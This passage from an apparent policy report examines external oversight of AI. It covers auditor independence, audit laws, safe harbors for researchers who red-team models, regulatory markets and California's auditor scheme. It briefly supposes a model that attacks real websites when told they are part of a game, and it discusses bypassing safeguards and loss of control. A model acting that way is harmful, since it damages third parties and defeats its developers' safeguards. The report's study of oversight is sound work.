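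An auditor with a legal right of access would still need the company's engineers to explain how the system works, so Mökander and colleagues have a point. But the auditor would no longer have to make concessions on the questions or the report to get documents. Familiarity would remain a problem, because the supplier audits suggest that people go easier on those they have dealt with before, and an auditor who works beside a developer's staff for months may do the same.

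### What working auditors reported

In 2022, Costanza-Chock, Harvey, Raji and colleagues published *Who Audits the Auditors?*, a survey of the AI auditing field. They identified 438 people at 189 organisations involved in or close to AI auditing, interviewed leaders in the field and received 152 survey responses. Only 56 respondents had taken part in an audit themselves, and most responses came from the United States and Europe. The survey predates ChatGPT, so it mainly covers systems built for a single task.

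Costanza-Chock and colleagues count an auditor hired by the company as a second party and reserve "third party" for people with no contract with the company. Among second-party auditors, 58% lacked access to data or technical details they needed, compared with 50% of third-party auditors and no in-house auditors. These groups were very small, so the difference between 58% and 50% means little. Still, a contract evidently did not guarantee access.

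Getting the company to act was harder still. About two-thirds of the auditors who answered had no commitment from the company to fix the problems they found, and 80% had recommended changes that were never made. Only 7% used a standard set of methods and tools. Among respondents, 95% favoured making audits compulsory and 82% favoured requiring companies to disclose at least the main results. Yet of 43 auditors asked for a link to their methods, only seven gave one, and only four linked to any results. Cathy O'Neil, who runs ORCAA, said that if she demanded disclosure, clients "simply won't hire me."

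This is a good argument for a legal duty to publish, since a client could not then avoid publication by choosing a more discreet auditor. The respondents were less enthusiastic about some other ideas that Raji and colleagues supported. They ranked incident reporting third among 13 priorities for regulation but accreditation of auditors near the bottom. Nearly three-quarters preferred several specialised regulators to a central one. Established auditors may have their own reasons to dislike accreditation, but they also raised a fair concern that it could become a rubber stamp or exclude journalists and campaigners. Costanza-Chock and colleagues recommended only that policymakers consider accreditation.

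### Compulsory audits in New York and the EU

New York City's law on audits of hiring software, Local Law 144 of 2021, took effect in 2023. The European Commission's draft of the Digital Services Act proposed yearly independent audits of very large online platforms. Both rules solve the problem that auditors ranked highest in the survey, getting companies to agree to an audit at all, but they do much less about who chooses and pays the auditor.

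The council's proposal called for "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor" but, as Raji and colleagues point out, did not explain how to select or vet one. The Commission's draft was clearer, but under its definition an auditor could be independent even if the platform had chosen and paid it directly. Both allowed the arrangement that had failed in Gujarat, where audits were also compulsory and plants could lose their water and electricity for not submitting one.

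The two rules also went to opposite extremes on scope. New York specified a bias audit in some detail, which makes reports easier to compare but leaves out other faults, such as a tool's failure to pick good employees. O'Neil worried that laws would define an audit too narrowly. The European draft covered systems so large that, according to Raji and colleagues, no auditor could examine a whole platform alone. It also gave little guidance on turning broad legal terms into measurable expectations. Among outside researchers, it gave only academics access to data, which excluded journalists and campaign groups.

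Auditors of large platforms may behave better than those in Gujarat because they have more reputation to lose. Duflo and colleagues accept that audit firms have better incentives in a market with a few well-known firms, even when clients choose and pay them. But they add that recent American history suggests these incentives are not enough without regulatory oversight.

### Six criteria for frontier models

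Most of this evidence concerns fairly narrow systems. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) applies similar ideas to the most capable language models. It uses "external scrutiny" to mean audits, red teaming and research by people the developer does not employ, and sets out six criteria whose initials spell ASPIRE.

- Access. Outsiders need much of what Bucknall and Trager wanted in a research API, as well as the original model, the finished product and data on the model's effects. Governments should require developers to provide this securely to qualified people.
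- Searching attitude. Fixed tests are easy to game, as Volkswagen showed by designing cars that met emissions standards only while regulators were testing them. Outsiders should look for dangers nobody has listed yet. Several teams could compete, with rewards for finding flaws and legal protection for honest work.
- Proportionality. A model should face more scrutiny if it is more capable, more novel, or likely to affect more people. Regulators would have to start from a prediction of its abilities and adjust when they learn more.
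- Independence. The developer must give up some control over who does the work and how they are paid, what they study, what access they get and what happens to the results. This criterion comes largely from Raji and colleagues.
- Resources. Outsiders need enough money, computing power and time. A rushed certification process contributed to the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and the most capable models should have at least six months of outside testing before release.
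- Expertise. No single team knows enough about a model with so many uses. Some of the necessary knowledge, particularly about biological weapons, may exist only in a few government bodies.

An open-ended search for dangers is hard to combine with the advice to give auditors precise questions. An auditor who knows only that a model might be dangerous has no specific rule to test it against, such as a section of the Fair Housing Act. Anderljung and colleagues suggest a sensible compromise, in which standards fix the aims of an evaluation and leave the methods open. Paying for results is also harder here. The Gujarat scheme could reward accuracy because re-checks supplied an independent reading. A bounty for flaws rewards auditors who exaggerate, unless somebody checks their findings.

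Anderljung and colleagues took the six-month figure from GPT-4, which they say had that much evaluation before release. Outside evaluators in the industry have sometimes had only about a week.

### Frontier AI auditing in 2026

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) brought many of these ideas together. It defines such auditing as work in which third parties rigorously verify frontier developers' claims about safety and security, and judge their systems and practices against relevant standards, using deep and secure access to non-public information. Miles Brundage had led the 2020 report that recommended only a task force on third-party audits. Several of his co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that do outside assessments, and would presumably get more work if developers followed the paper's advice.

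Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally. The auditors would cover deliberate misuse, unintended AI behaviour, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. A finding would lapse when the facts behind it changed, for instance after a major update to a model.

They also propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit justifies. These are different from the access levels that Charnock and colleagues proposed, although the assurance levels differ partly in how much access auditors have. AAL-1 is the best of current practice, and they recommend it as a starting point for all frontier developers. At AAL-2, the near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's word and look at risks across the organisation. AAL-3 and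 AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out any deception by the company serious enough to matter. This standard is very demanding because the company runs the computers and employs nearly everyone who understands them.

Brundage and colleagues find that most outside assessments today use only public information and products. When developers share more, they usually do so under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Standards for these assessments are at an early stage, and the developer can strongly influence the timing, the scope and what gets published. Even AAL-1, the lowest of the four levels, would therefore be an improvement for many companies.

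To protect independence, Brundage and colleagues would have auditors disclose their financial ties and work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. People moving between AI companies and auditors would have to wait before starting the new job. A company could correct factual errors in a draft report but could not influence its conclusions. Brundage and colleagues also revive two of the earlier proposals, an accreditation scheme and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the American accounting board. The government would approve this body's standards, and it could take away an auditor's accreditation.

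The paper is more cautious about money. It calls for urgent work on making auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, and an appendix discusses alternatives, but none of its eight recommended next steps changes who pays for an audit. Two of the steps would give other parties a stake in the result. Governments would require audits when they buy AI systems, and would require the developers selling to them to carry explicit insurance against AI risks. An insurer that must pay for damage would have a reason to want an accurate audit, even if the developer would prefer a lenient one.

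## Legal protection for researchers who test without permission

Companies tend to look for problems that would bother their customers, but the people an algorithm harms are often not customers. Raji and colleagues give the example of policing software, whose makers put the needs of the police ahead of those of residents. Auditors usually get access because a company has hired them or a law requires it. Many of the people who first exposed harm from algorithms had no contract or law to give them access, and nothing to protect them if the company objected.

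### What uninvited researchers risked

Facebook sent a cease-and-desist demand to New York University researchers who were studying how it delivers advertisements. Instagram, which Facebook owns, threatened legal action against AlgorithmWatch, a German watchdog group. Both projects relied on volunteers to collect data from the platforms, and Raji and colleagues note that companies can halt such work by claiming that it violates privacy or intellectual property. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, subpoenaed campaigners who had been scrutinising it.

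Platforms also banned common research methods in their terms of service. These included scraping, which means collecting web pages automatically, and the use of sock puppets, which are invented accounts (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024, *External researcher access to closed foundation models*). The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access, and it lets companies sue for their losses. If a company's terms decide what counts as authorised, breaking them could violate the Act.

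American courts have narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court held that researchers would not violate it by using fake accounts to test whether online algorithms discriminate. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people entitled to see information do not exceed their authorisation by looking at it for an improper reason. For example, an employee who may open a customer database does not violate the Act by looking up a neighbour. The Court asked whether the "gates" to the information were up or down, but did not settle whether a gate must be technical, like a password, or can be contractual.

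In May 2022, the Justice Department announced that it would not charge people for good-faith security research. The policy covers those who access a computer solely to find or fix a security flaw, take care to avoid harm and use what they learn mainly to improve security or safety. This helped people who look for ordinary software flaws, but companies can still sue. The policy also may not protect researchers who test chatbots for bias, because a chatbot that gives women worse career advice than men doesn't obviously have a security flaw.

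### Terms of service for language models

The developer of a closed language model has more control over researchers than a social network does, because researchers need an account to use the model and cannot see what it tells other users. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found that the leading companies' terms prohibited much of what a safety tester does, such as bypassing a model's safeguards or making it produce hate speech. They knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney.

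The paper's main example is its co-author Reid Southen, an artist who had found that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. It gave suspended users no refund, and their losses soon reached hundreds of dollars. It also banned credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard to open a new account. The company's terms warned users who knowingly infringed copyright and cost it money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You."

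It is hard to say how common such suspensions were, because Longpre and colleagues withheld most of the details to protect researchers' anonymity. They describe OpenAI's enforcement as often lax, but their sample does not include people who avoided the work out of fear. They report that some researchers picked milder topics or shared findings only with close contacts. Many worked on Meta's Llama 2 because they could run it on their own computers without risking an account suspension.

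They report no case of a developer suing a safety researcher. The closest case they cite is a copyright suit by the New York Times, in which OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. Harrington and Vermeulen think that a tester who uses ordinary prompts from an authorised account to get forbidden text out of a model has arguably only broken a contract. Opening a new account after a ban looks more like bypassing an access restriction, so a suspension may also weaken a researcher's legal position.

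Copyright law is another risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets companies sue people who bypass technical locks on copyrighted works, and in 2023 a petitioner asked for an exemption for research on bias in generative AI. The US Copyright Office did not grant one, partly because it thought the section did not apply to common research techniques. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* notes that researchers could cite this reasoning in response to a legal threat, but other techniques may still be risky.

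### Access programmes run by the companies

Developers also offered official access for research, but they chose who received it. In 2024 Harrington and Vermeulen found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere subsidised API access for researchers whose applications they approved. OpenAI took four to six weeks to decide and did not reply to applicants it rejected. Longpre and colleagues report that researchers had a strong impression that knowing someone at the company helped.

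Anthropic offered approved researchers $1,000 of credit but did not exempt them from its usage policy, so they could apparently still lose their accounts for testing forbidden behaviour. It also donated credits for ten researchers to the National AI Research Resource, a US government programme that gives scientists computing power, but reserved them for work on climate change and excluded evaluations of its model, Claude. OpenAI was less restrictive and gave the programme $1 million of credits for research on safety, evaluation and effects on society.

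### The safe harbor proposal

In March 2024 Longpre and colleagues asked developers to make two voluntary promises. The first was a legal safe harbor, under which a developer would not sue or threaten anyone over good-faith research and would waive any terms of service that prohibited it. If somebody else sued the researcher, the developer would make it known that the research had been done in good faith.

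In return, researchers would test only the systems covered by the policy, avoid harming users and leave other people's data alone. They would report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The promise would cover testing for any behaviour that the usage policy forbids, such as hate speech, as well as for security holes. The company could not be the sole judge of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic were under their existing security research policies.

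Companies cannot promise researchers that the state will not prosecute them. Generating certain images is a crime in some places, even as part of a test, so Longpre and colleagues also wanted governments to issue guidance and, where appropriate, create their own safe harbors.

The second promise was a technical safe harbor to protect researchers' access, since a promise not to sue is of little use without it. The developer would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research. It would give anyone it suspended a transparent way to appeal, and restore accounts it had closed wrongly. It could not restrict research merely because the results might hurt the company.

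Developers had already tried something similar on a small scale. At the hacker conference DEF CON in 2023, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Cohere supplied models through special connections that let people enter inappropriate prompts without being banned. More than 2,200 people took part, using secure laptops from the organisers.

### Telling researchers from attackers

Attackers could pose as researchers to claim this protection. Someone testing whether a model will explain how to make a nerve agent may type the same words as someone who wants to make one.

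Longpre and colleagues propose deciding who qualifies for the legal safe harbor afterwards, based on what each person did. Anyone who misused a flaw or published it too early would have broken the conditions, and the company could sue as before. This works well for lawsuits, because the threat of being sued still deters attackers. It works less well for account suspensions, which are meant to stop harm before it happens.

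One way to protect accounts is to vet researchers in advance. Universities, government bodies or non-profits would approve them, and each organisation would have its own API keys, so the developer could trace misuse back to it. The University of Michigan had played a similar role for researchers who studied Meta's social media data.

Another approach combines registration with later review. Researchers would tell the developer who they are, what they plan to test, which rules they expect to break and when. If the developer's software flagged an account, staff could suspend it if it was unregistered, but would otherwise compare its activity with the registered plan. Researchers who still lost access could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer and with a decision in about 30 days.

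Requiring a university department to vouch for testers would exclude most attackers, but it might also exclude an artist like Southen. A stricter test of affiliation excludes more of the uninvited people whom the safe harbor is supposed to protect. Longpre and colleagues accept that the effects on misuse need more study.

Harrington and Vermeulen, in a report supported by the Mozilla Foundation, recommended an independent body to vet researchers, distribute subsidised access and authorise deeper access through a research API or a secure environment. This would take the final decision on access away from developers, whereas the review board that Liang and colleagues proposed in 2022 could only advise them.

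The body could start on a voluntary basis, perhaps within the US National Science Foundation. But developers had been slow to give even the British government's testers early access, so Harrington and Vermeulen thought a law might be necessary. They would base it on the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets a large online platform refuse an approved researcher's request only if it doesn't have the data or if sharing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information. They also advised anyone studying a released product to use the public version, because a company might supply researchers with a slightly different model.

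### Reporting flaws that several models share

A safe harbor protects the person who finds a flaw but does not ensure that everyone affected hears about it. A flaw can affect many companies, because the same trick often defeats several companies' safeguards and products built on a model share its weaknesses. In 2023 the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, argued that the disclosure practices used in software security should eventually extend to flaws in how AI models behave. Researchers would give a company time to fix a problem before publishing it, and the company would not retaliate.

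In March 2025 Longpre and a larger group, including specialists in software security and law, turned this into a fuller proposal called *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Researchers would describe flaws on a standard form, so that companies could reproduce them and decide which were urgent. Developers would accept reports on a broad range of flaws and legally protect the people who sent them. A shared system would then pass each report to the other developers and firms it concerned. Its operators would have to time this carefully, because a report that reaches many companies before any has a fix is more likely to leak.

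### What companies and governments adopted

OpenAI read an early draft of the safe harbor paper in January 2024 and, before the paper came out, extended its existing safe harbor for security research to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". The scope was still somewhat unclear, and the word "academic" gives journalists little assurance that they are covered. Cohere allowed people to attack its models if they reported any harmful output immediately and used it only to document the test. But *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, February 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

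In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs programs through which firms reward people for reporting flaws, published the closest thing to a common standard, the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*. A HackerOne customer that adopts it promises not to sue over good-faith AI research, even if the researcher bypasses technical protections, and grants limited exemptions from its terms of service. The statement covers any "unintended outcome" as well as security flaws. It includes nearly all of the legal half of the 2024 proposal but omits most of the technical half, since the firm does not promise appeals or the return of suspended accounts, and the statement does not specify who decides whether research was in good faith.

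The promise applies only to AI systems that the firm owns or controls. A start-up that builds a housing-law chatbot on another company's model could invite people to test the chatbot, but could not stop the model's developer from acting against them.

*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic kept tighter control of outside testing. OpenAI selected the members of its testing network and commissioned their work, for some as little as five to ten hours a year. Researchers could apply separately to study safety and misuse. Anthropic's policy protected people who tested its systems solely to find a reportable vulnerability and did only what was needed to prove it. They could not tell anyone else about the vulnerability without notice from the company, though Anthropic said it supported their right to publish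 and only wanted to coordinate the timing.

Governments had done less. HackerOne had asked the Justice Department to explain how its 2022 policy applied to AI, but the department had given no further guidance by January 2026. That month, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, told Johnson that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research." The EU's Cyber Resilience Act encourages member states to adopt guidelines against prosecuting security researchers and to exempt them from civil liability, but only in its recitals, the introductory text that explains the law's purpose. It therefore does not create a safe harbor.

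Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (August 2026) examined ten US state bills on frontier AI and found no safe harbor for security researchers who use AI models in their work. The bills could also affect researchers who test the models themselves. One of them, in Michigan, would require large developers to treat a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model" as a critical risk. A developer that has to plan for such attacks has a reason to suspend the accounts of users whose prompts resemble one.

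## Licensed private auditors or government evaluators

A researcher who tests a model without permission can publish what she finds, but she cannot make the developer open its records or postpone a launch. Auditors would need a contract or a law for those powers. A government could employ the auditors, or license private ones and require developers to use them. Many proposals since 2023 combine the two approaches.

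### Five possible auditors

Mökander and colleagues listed five kinds of body that could audit language models, without choosing between them. Each has precedents in other fields.

- A private firm. The developer would pick and pay it, as companies do with their accountants. Competition pushes such firms to improve their methods, which is useful when models change every few months. But a firm that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient, as the pollution auditors in Gujarat were.
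- A government agency, such as the US Food and Drug Administration. It could apply the same tests to every developer without depending on any of them for work. It might also be slow, and other countries might not accept its verdicts.
- An industry body. American nuclear power companies set one up after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Many of its inspectors come from other plants, so they know where to look, but the public doesn't see their reports. Power companies also had a strong reason to check one another, because another accident anywhere would have hurt them all. AI developers have some of the same reason, but they compete more directly for customers.
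- A non-profit organisation. Consumer Reports buys the products it tests in ordinary shops and publishes the results. A non-profit can do the same with a chatbot, but it needs the developer's help to see anything more, and it has to raise money from somebody.
- An international organisation, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Common inspections would make it harder for a developer to escape scrutiny by moving abroad. But the inspectors could go only where governments had agreed to let them in, and such agreements usually take years.

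These arrangements can overlap, since a government can pay a private firm or send a non-profit to inspect a company.

### Internal tests, outside research and audits

In May 2023, researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and non-profits published *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023), which proposed two kinds of test for models that might be able to break into computers or manipulate people. A dangerous capability evaluation checks whether a model could do such things, and an alignment evaluation checks whether it is inclined to.

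Under the proposal, the developer's staff would test the model, outside researchers would get access to study it, and external auditors would assess it independently. The results would guide decisions about training, release and security, and keep policymakers informed.

Suppose a developer's staff test a model every week during training and notice that it has begun to find unknown flaws in software. They can stop the training run that afternoon. Nobody outside the company could react so fast, because only the company has the half-trained model. Later, researchers with access through an interface discover that the model attacks real websites if told that the sites are part of a game, which the developer's staff had not thought of trying. An auditor then repeats the most important tests on the finished model, adds some of its own, and judges whether the safeguards are good enough for release.

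None of the three could easily replace the others. For example, outside researchers may have better ideas than the developer's staff, but they study what interests them and have no duty to cover everything, whereas an auditor might have that duty.

Auditors evaluate a model, but unless a law or contract says otherwise, the developer decides whether to train and release it, even if the auditors think it shouldn't. A government that wants to change this has to decide whether to evaluate models itself or have somebody else do it.

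### Regulatory markets

The most developed proposal for handing oversight to private bodies is the regulatory market, which the 2020 report on trustworthy AI had mentioned as an option. Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, set it out in detail in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). The scheme has three main actors: governments, private regulators, and the companies that build or use AI.

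1. The government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for driverless cars. It does not tell companies how to achieve them.
2. Private organisations, which may be for-profit or non-profit, develop ways to achieve the outcomes. These might include monitoring hardware, tools for assessing risk, or procedures for handling complaints.
3. The government licenses several of these organisations in each field, so that they have to compete.
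4. Each AI company must buy regulatory services from one of them, but may choose which. It then has to follow that regulator's rules.
5. The government checks whether the regulators are achieving the outcomes, and can take away the licence of one that isn't.

An auditor reports on what a company has done, while a private regulator also writes the detailed rules and supervises the company day to day.

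Suppose a government decides that a homework chatbot may give a child dangerous advice in no more than one conversation in a million. One private regulator requires its clients to install software that scans every answer. Another tests each new version before release and reads a sample of the logs. A chatbot company picks the second because it is cheaper and slows the product down less. The government then samples conversations from both regulators' clients. If the second regulator's clients exceed the limit, that regulator loses its licence and its clients have to find another regulator.

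Clark and Hadfield want the government to set how well all private regulators must achieve the public goals, and the regulators to compete instead on matters such as price and convenience. A regulator that finds a cheaper way to meet that standard wins customers, whereas a government official who finds one may get no reward. Private regulators could also pay the salaries needed to attract people who understand the technology.

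The approach might suit companies that sell in many countries. Hadfield and Clark (2023) argue in *Regulatory Markets* that private regulators could tailor their services to what different governments require, without having to coordinate globally. In a later version, they note that Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who had long wanted to leave AI regulation to industry, called in 2024 for a market in AI testing companies.

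Companies that can choose their regulator may choose the most lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later collapsed. Clark and Hadfield propose that the government oversee the private regulators, which works only if the government can tell when one is failing.

The government can compare private regulators' records on homework chatbots, because there are millions of conversations to sample. This is much harder for rare disasters. Suppose that one regulator's clients have a 2% chance each year of causing a catastrophe, and a better regulator's clients have a 0.2% chance. After five years, the worse regulator still has about a 90% chance of a clean record, compared with 99% for the better one. The government can't learn much by comparing their records, and waiting for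 more data would risk a catastrophe. It would have to judge the regulators' methods instead, which would require many of the experts that the market was meant to make unnecessary.

Hadfield and Clark argue that governments should act quickly to add regulatory markets to their options, though they do not claim that these markets will work in all circumstances. The case for them seems strongest for harms that are common and easy to count, and weakest for the extreme risks that Shevlane and colleagues had in mind.

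### Paying regulators to stay alert

In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) tested the idea with evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy the strategies that earn the most. They compared two ways for a government to reward private regulators. A "bounty incentive" pays a regulator only when it catches unsafe behaviour. A "vigilant incentive" pays it unless it fails to detect unsafe behaviour. In their model, the bounties destabilised the market, while the vigilant incentives kept it working.

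A simplified game with invented numbers shows why. A company can work safely or cut corners. Cutting corners earns it an extra *s*, but it loses *f* if its regulator catches it. The regulator can be careful or careless. Being careful costs it an extra *c* and raises its probability of catching a company that cuts corners from *p*(low) to *p*(high). The government pays the regulator *g*.

Suppose a company would gain $20 million by cutting corners and lose $50 million if its regulator caught it. The company will cut corners if its chance of being caught is below 40%. With a careful regulator that catches 80% of offenders, its expected penalty would be $40 million, so it would work safely. With a careless regulator that catches 20%, its expected penalty would be only $10 million, so it would cut corners.

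| Regulator | Its client | Regulator's expected profit with a bounty | Regulator's expected profit with a vigilant incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Works safely | −*c* = −$1 million | *g* − *c* = $1 million |
| Careless | Cuts corners | *p*(low) × *g* = $0.4 million | *p*(low) × *g* = $0.4 million |

With a bounty, the careful regulator loses money because it deters its client so well that there is nothing to catch. Regulators learn to be careless, and companies learn that they can cut corners. With a vigilant incentive, the careful regulator is paid even when its client gives it nothing to report, so being careful is the better strategy as long as *g* is more than *c* / (1 − *p*(low)), which is $1.25 million here.

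This result depends on companies knowing how careful their regulators are. If they couldn't tell, they would behave the same under either kind. Each extra offender caught would then be worth the same $2 million to the regulator under both schemes, and the vigilant incentive would lose its advantage. Bova and colleagues likewise say that vigilant incentives work because AI companies respond to how likely regulators are to detect unsafe behaviour. That seems realistic, since a company that deals with a regulator every week would probably notice whether anyone reads its reports.

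A bigger problem is that the government has to discover what the regulator missed. If it discovered only half of the missed cases, the careless regulator in the example would lose its payment 40% of the time and expect to earn $1.2 million, more than the careful regulator's $1 million. The government could pay more, but Bova and colleagues advise against generous incentives unless the possible harm to others is very large, because such incentives can lead to overregulation.

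The example also gives each company a fixed regulator, whereas in a regulatory market the company chooses. With the example's figures, a company would gain $10 million on average by choosing the careless regulator and cutting corners. It could share that gain with the regulator through higher fees, which might easily outweigh a $2 million payment from the government. Keeping regulators careful would therefore depend largely on the threat of losing a valuable licence.

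Bova and colleagues find that, under uncertainty, a regulatory market balances risk against overregulation much better than direct government regulation would, but that it still needs a vigilant government regulator to assess its effects. The Gujarat trial also suggests a need for oversight, since the new system there relied on people who went back and measured again.

### What the Senate heard in 2023

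In the United States, the best-known proposals of 2023 gave the government a larger role. On 16 May, Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee led by Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley. He suggested a new agency that would license the development of AI above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. He also wanted safety standards that included tests for dangerous capabilities, and audits by independent experts from outside both the company and the agency.

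Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, wanted a safety review before wide release, like the Food and Drug Administration's. He also wanted an agency that could monitor products after release and recall them. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred regulating particular uses of AI and relying more on existing regulators.

Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework for legislation in September. It would have required companies to register with an independent oversight body if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To get a licence, they would have had to test their models before release and report harmful incidents. The oversight body could have audited licence applicants, and its staff would have had to follow strict conflict-of-interest rules. The framework gave auditing powers to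 the licensing body itself, whereas Altman had wanted separate experts. The framework, a short outline, did not estimate how many auditors the body would need.

Altman's version has the advantage that an agency would not be checking its own licensing decisions. But he did not say who would choose the experts. If the developer chose them, the agency might license models based on the findings of auditors who wanted the developer's business.

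By 2026 at least one developer was asking for a similar mixture. In a June essay quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models to aircraft. He wanted a qualified third party to test models above a certain size for cyber risks, biological weapons, loss of control and the automation of AI research, and the government to be able to block or reverse a release if a model failed. Aviation is a slightly awkward precedent for third-party testing, because the US regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX.

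### How large a public evaluator would have to be

Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, studied nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries to determine which parts of AI auditing governments should do themselves. They considered how dangerous the technology is, how sensitive the information involved in an audit is, and how much it costs to verify companies' claims. Advanced AI raises concerns on all three counts. They therefore recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical evaluations, especially those that need access to a model's internals. Private auditors, under public oversight, would do much of the remaining work.

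A public body would also need extensive access to models and facilities. Its size should depend on how risky, large and concentrated the industry is. Stein and colleagues think auditing could require hundreds of employees in a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU, as it does in nuclear safety and the life sciences.

If such a body employed 300 people at an average cost of $250,000 a year, it would spend $75 million a year on staff alone. That is a small sum for a national government. Recruiting them would probably be harder than paying them, because developers would like to hire anyone who can test a frontier model well, usually for much more money. The estimate also comes by analogy from industries with different technology. An AI evaluator may have to start again after the next release, unlike a nuclear inspector, who visits a reactor that may run for decades.

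### Independence, secrets and speed

Private auditors find it hard to be strict with companies they rely on. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs", according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. He said this was because auditors want the companies to keep working with them. Changing who pays would not remove that pressure, because an auditor also needs the company's permission to see the next model. NPR also found that companies have more power than outside evaluators as long as there are no uniform rules.

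Government evaluators with a legal right of access would not need to please the company, but officials may hope for a job at a developer or want their own country's companies to win. An agency also answers to politicians, so a new administration that dislikes AI regulation can weaken every test in the country at once. With a dozen private auditors, it would have to put pressure on each one separately, though they would have less protection if the same government issued their licences.

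Governments are better suited to the most sensitive work, such as tests that draw on secret knowledge of weapons, because they already have procedures for handling classified information. A government evaluator also doesn't sell its services to the developer's competitors. However, a developer might not want to show a foreign government how its model works.

Private auditors are likely to be faster than government evaluators, because they can rewrite a test in a week, while an agency may have to consult the public before it changes a rule. But current evaluations are fast partly because of developers' timetables, and a government could give private auditors more time by requiring developers to wait for their results.

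Many of these problems depend more on who assigns the auditor's work than on who employs the auditor. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims about AI rest entirely on tests by the companies or by assessors they selected. It proposes an independent clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators. Private organisations would still do the testing, but their pay would not depend on the developer's approval.

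### California's independent verification organisations

California has gone further than any other American state in deciding who may audit AI. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, lets the state approve expert assessors, called independent verification organisations (IVOs). AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, requires certain AI auditors to register.

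The original SB 813 resembled a regulatory market. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which summarises the bill's successive versions, the Attorney General would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms. Each organization would have needed a plan for keeping risks at an acceptable level, including risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that escape control. It could then have certified AI models and applications, and revoked the certification of any that no longer met its requirements.

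If somebody sued a certified developer over an injury or damage to property, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, and the plaintiff would have had to prove otherwise. This would have given developers a strong reason to get certified without forcing them to. It would also have given them a reason to look for the easiest certificate, and the people a bad certificate failed to protect would have borne part of the loss.

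The legislature dropped the presumption. A later version of the bill would have created a seven-member commission to write two levels of standards, one for compliance with state law and a more demanding one for safety. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about fields as different as healthcare, finance and transport. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the Chamber also complained that the bill left unclear whether the commission would have to follow the usual rulemaking procedures. Encode, an advocacy group, wanted the legislature to appoint a meaningful share of the members so that no single branch of government would have undue influence. The legislature eventually dropped the commission and gave the work to the state's Government Operations Agency, which must convene working groups that include AI safety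 experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

#### Who gets approved

The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to write the application rules and the criteria for approving IVOs. An auditor applying to become an IVO must demonstrate its expertise and describe the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use. This leaves room for new methods, as Hadfield and Clark wanted, but two IVOs could reach different conclusions about the same model because they tested it differently.

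The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough qualified staff, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from the assessed company's control. An IVO may accept payment from that company at reasonable market rates if neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result. This prohibits a bonus for a favourable report, but the company can still decline to hire the same IVO the following year.

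The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing IVOs, for example for misrepresenting something in a report or for lapses in cybersecurity. Every IVO has to send the agency and the legislature a yearly report on its methods and on any changes in funding that affect its independence. The law does not require an IVO to send the state its findings about a company.

#### What a company gains

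GovBuddy's text expressly allows developers to build, release and operate AI systems in California without hiring an IVO. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney calls the scheme a "voluntary flexible framework". The agency must also publish a statement that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system.

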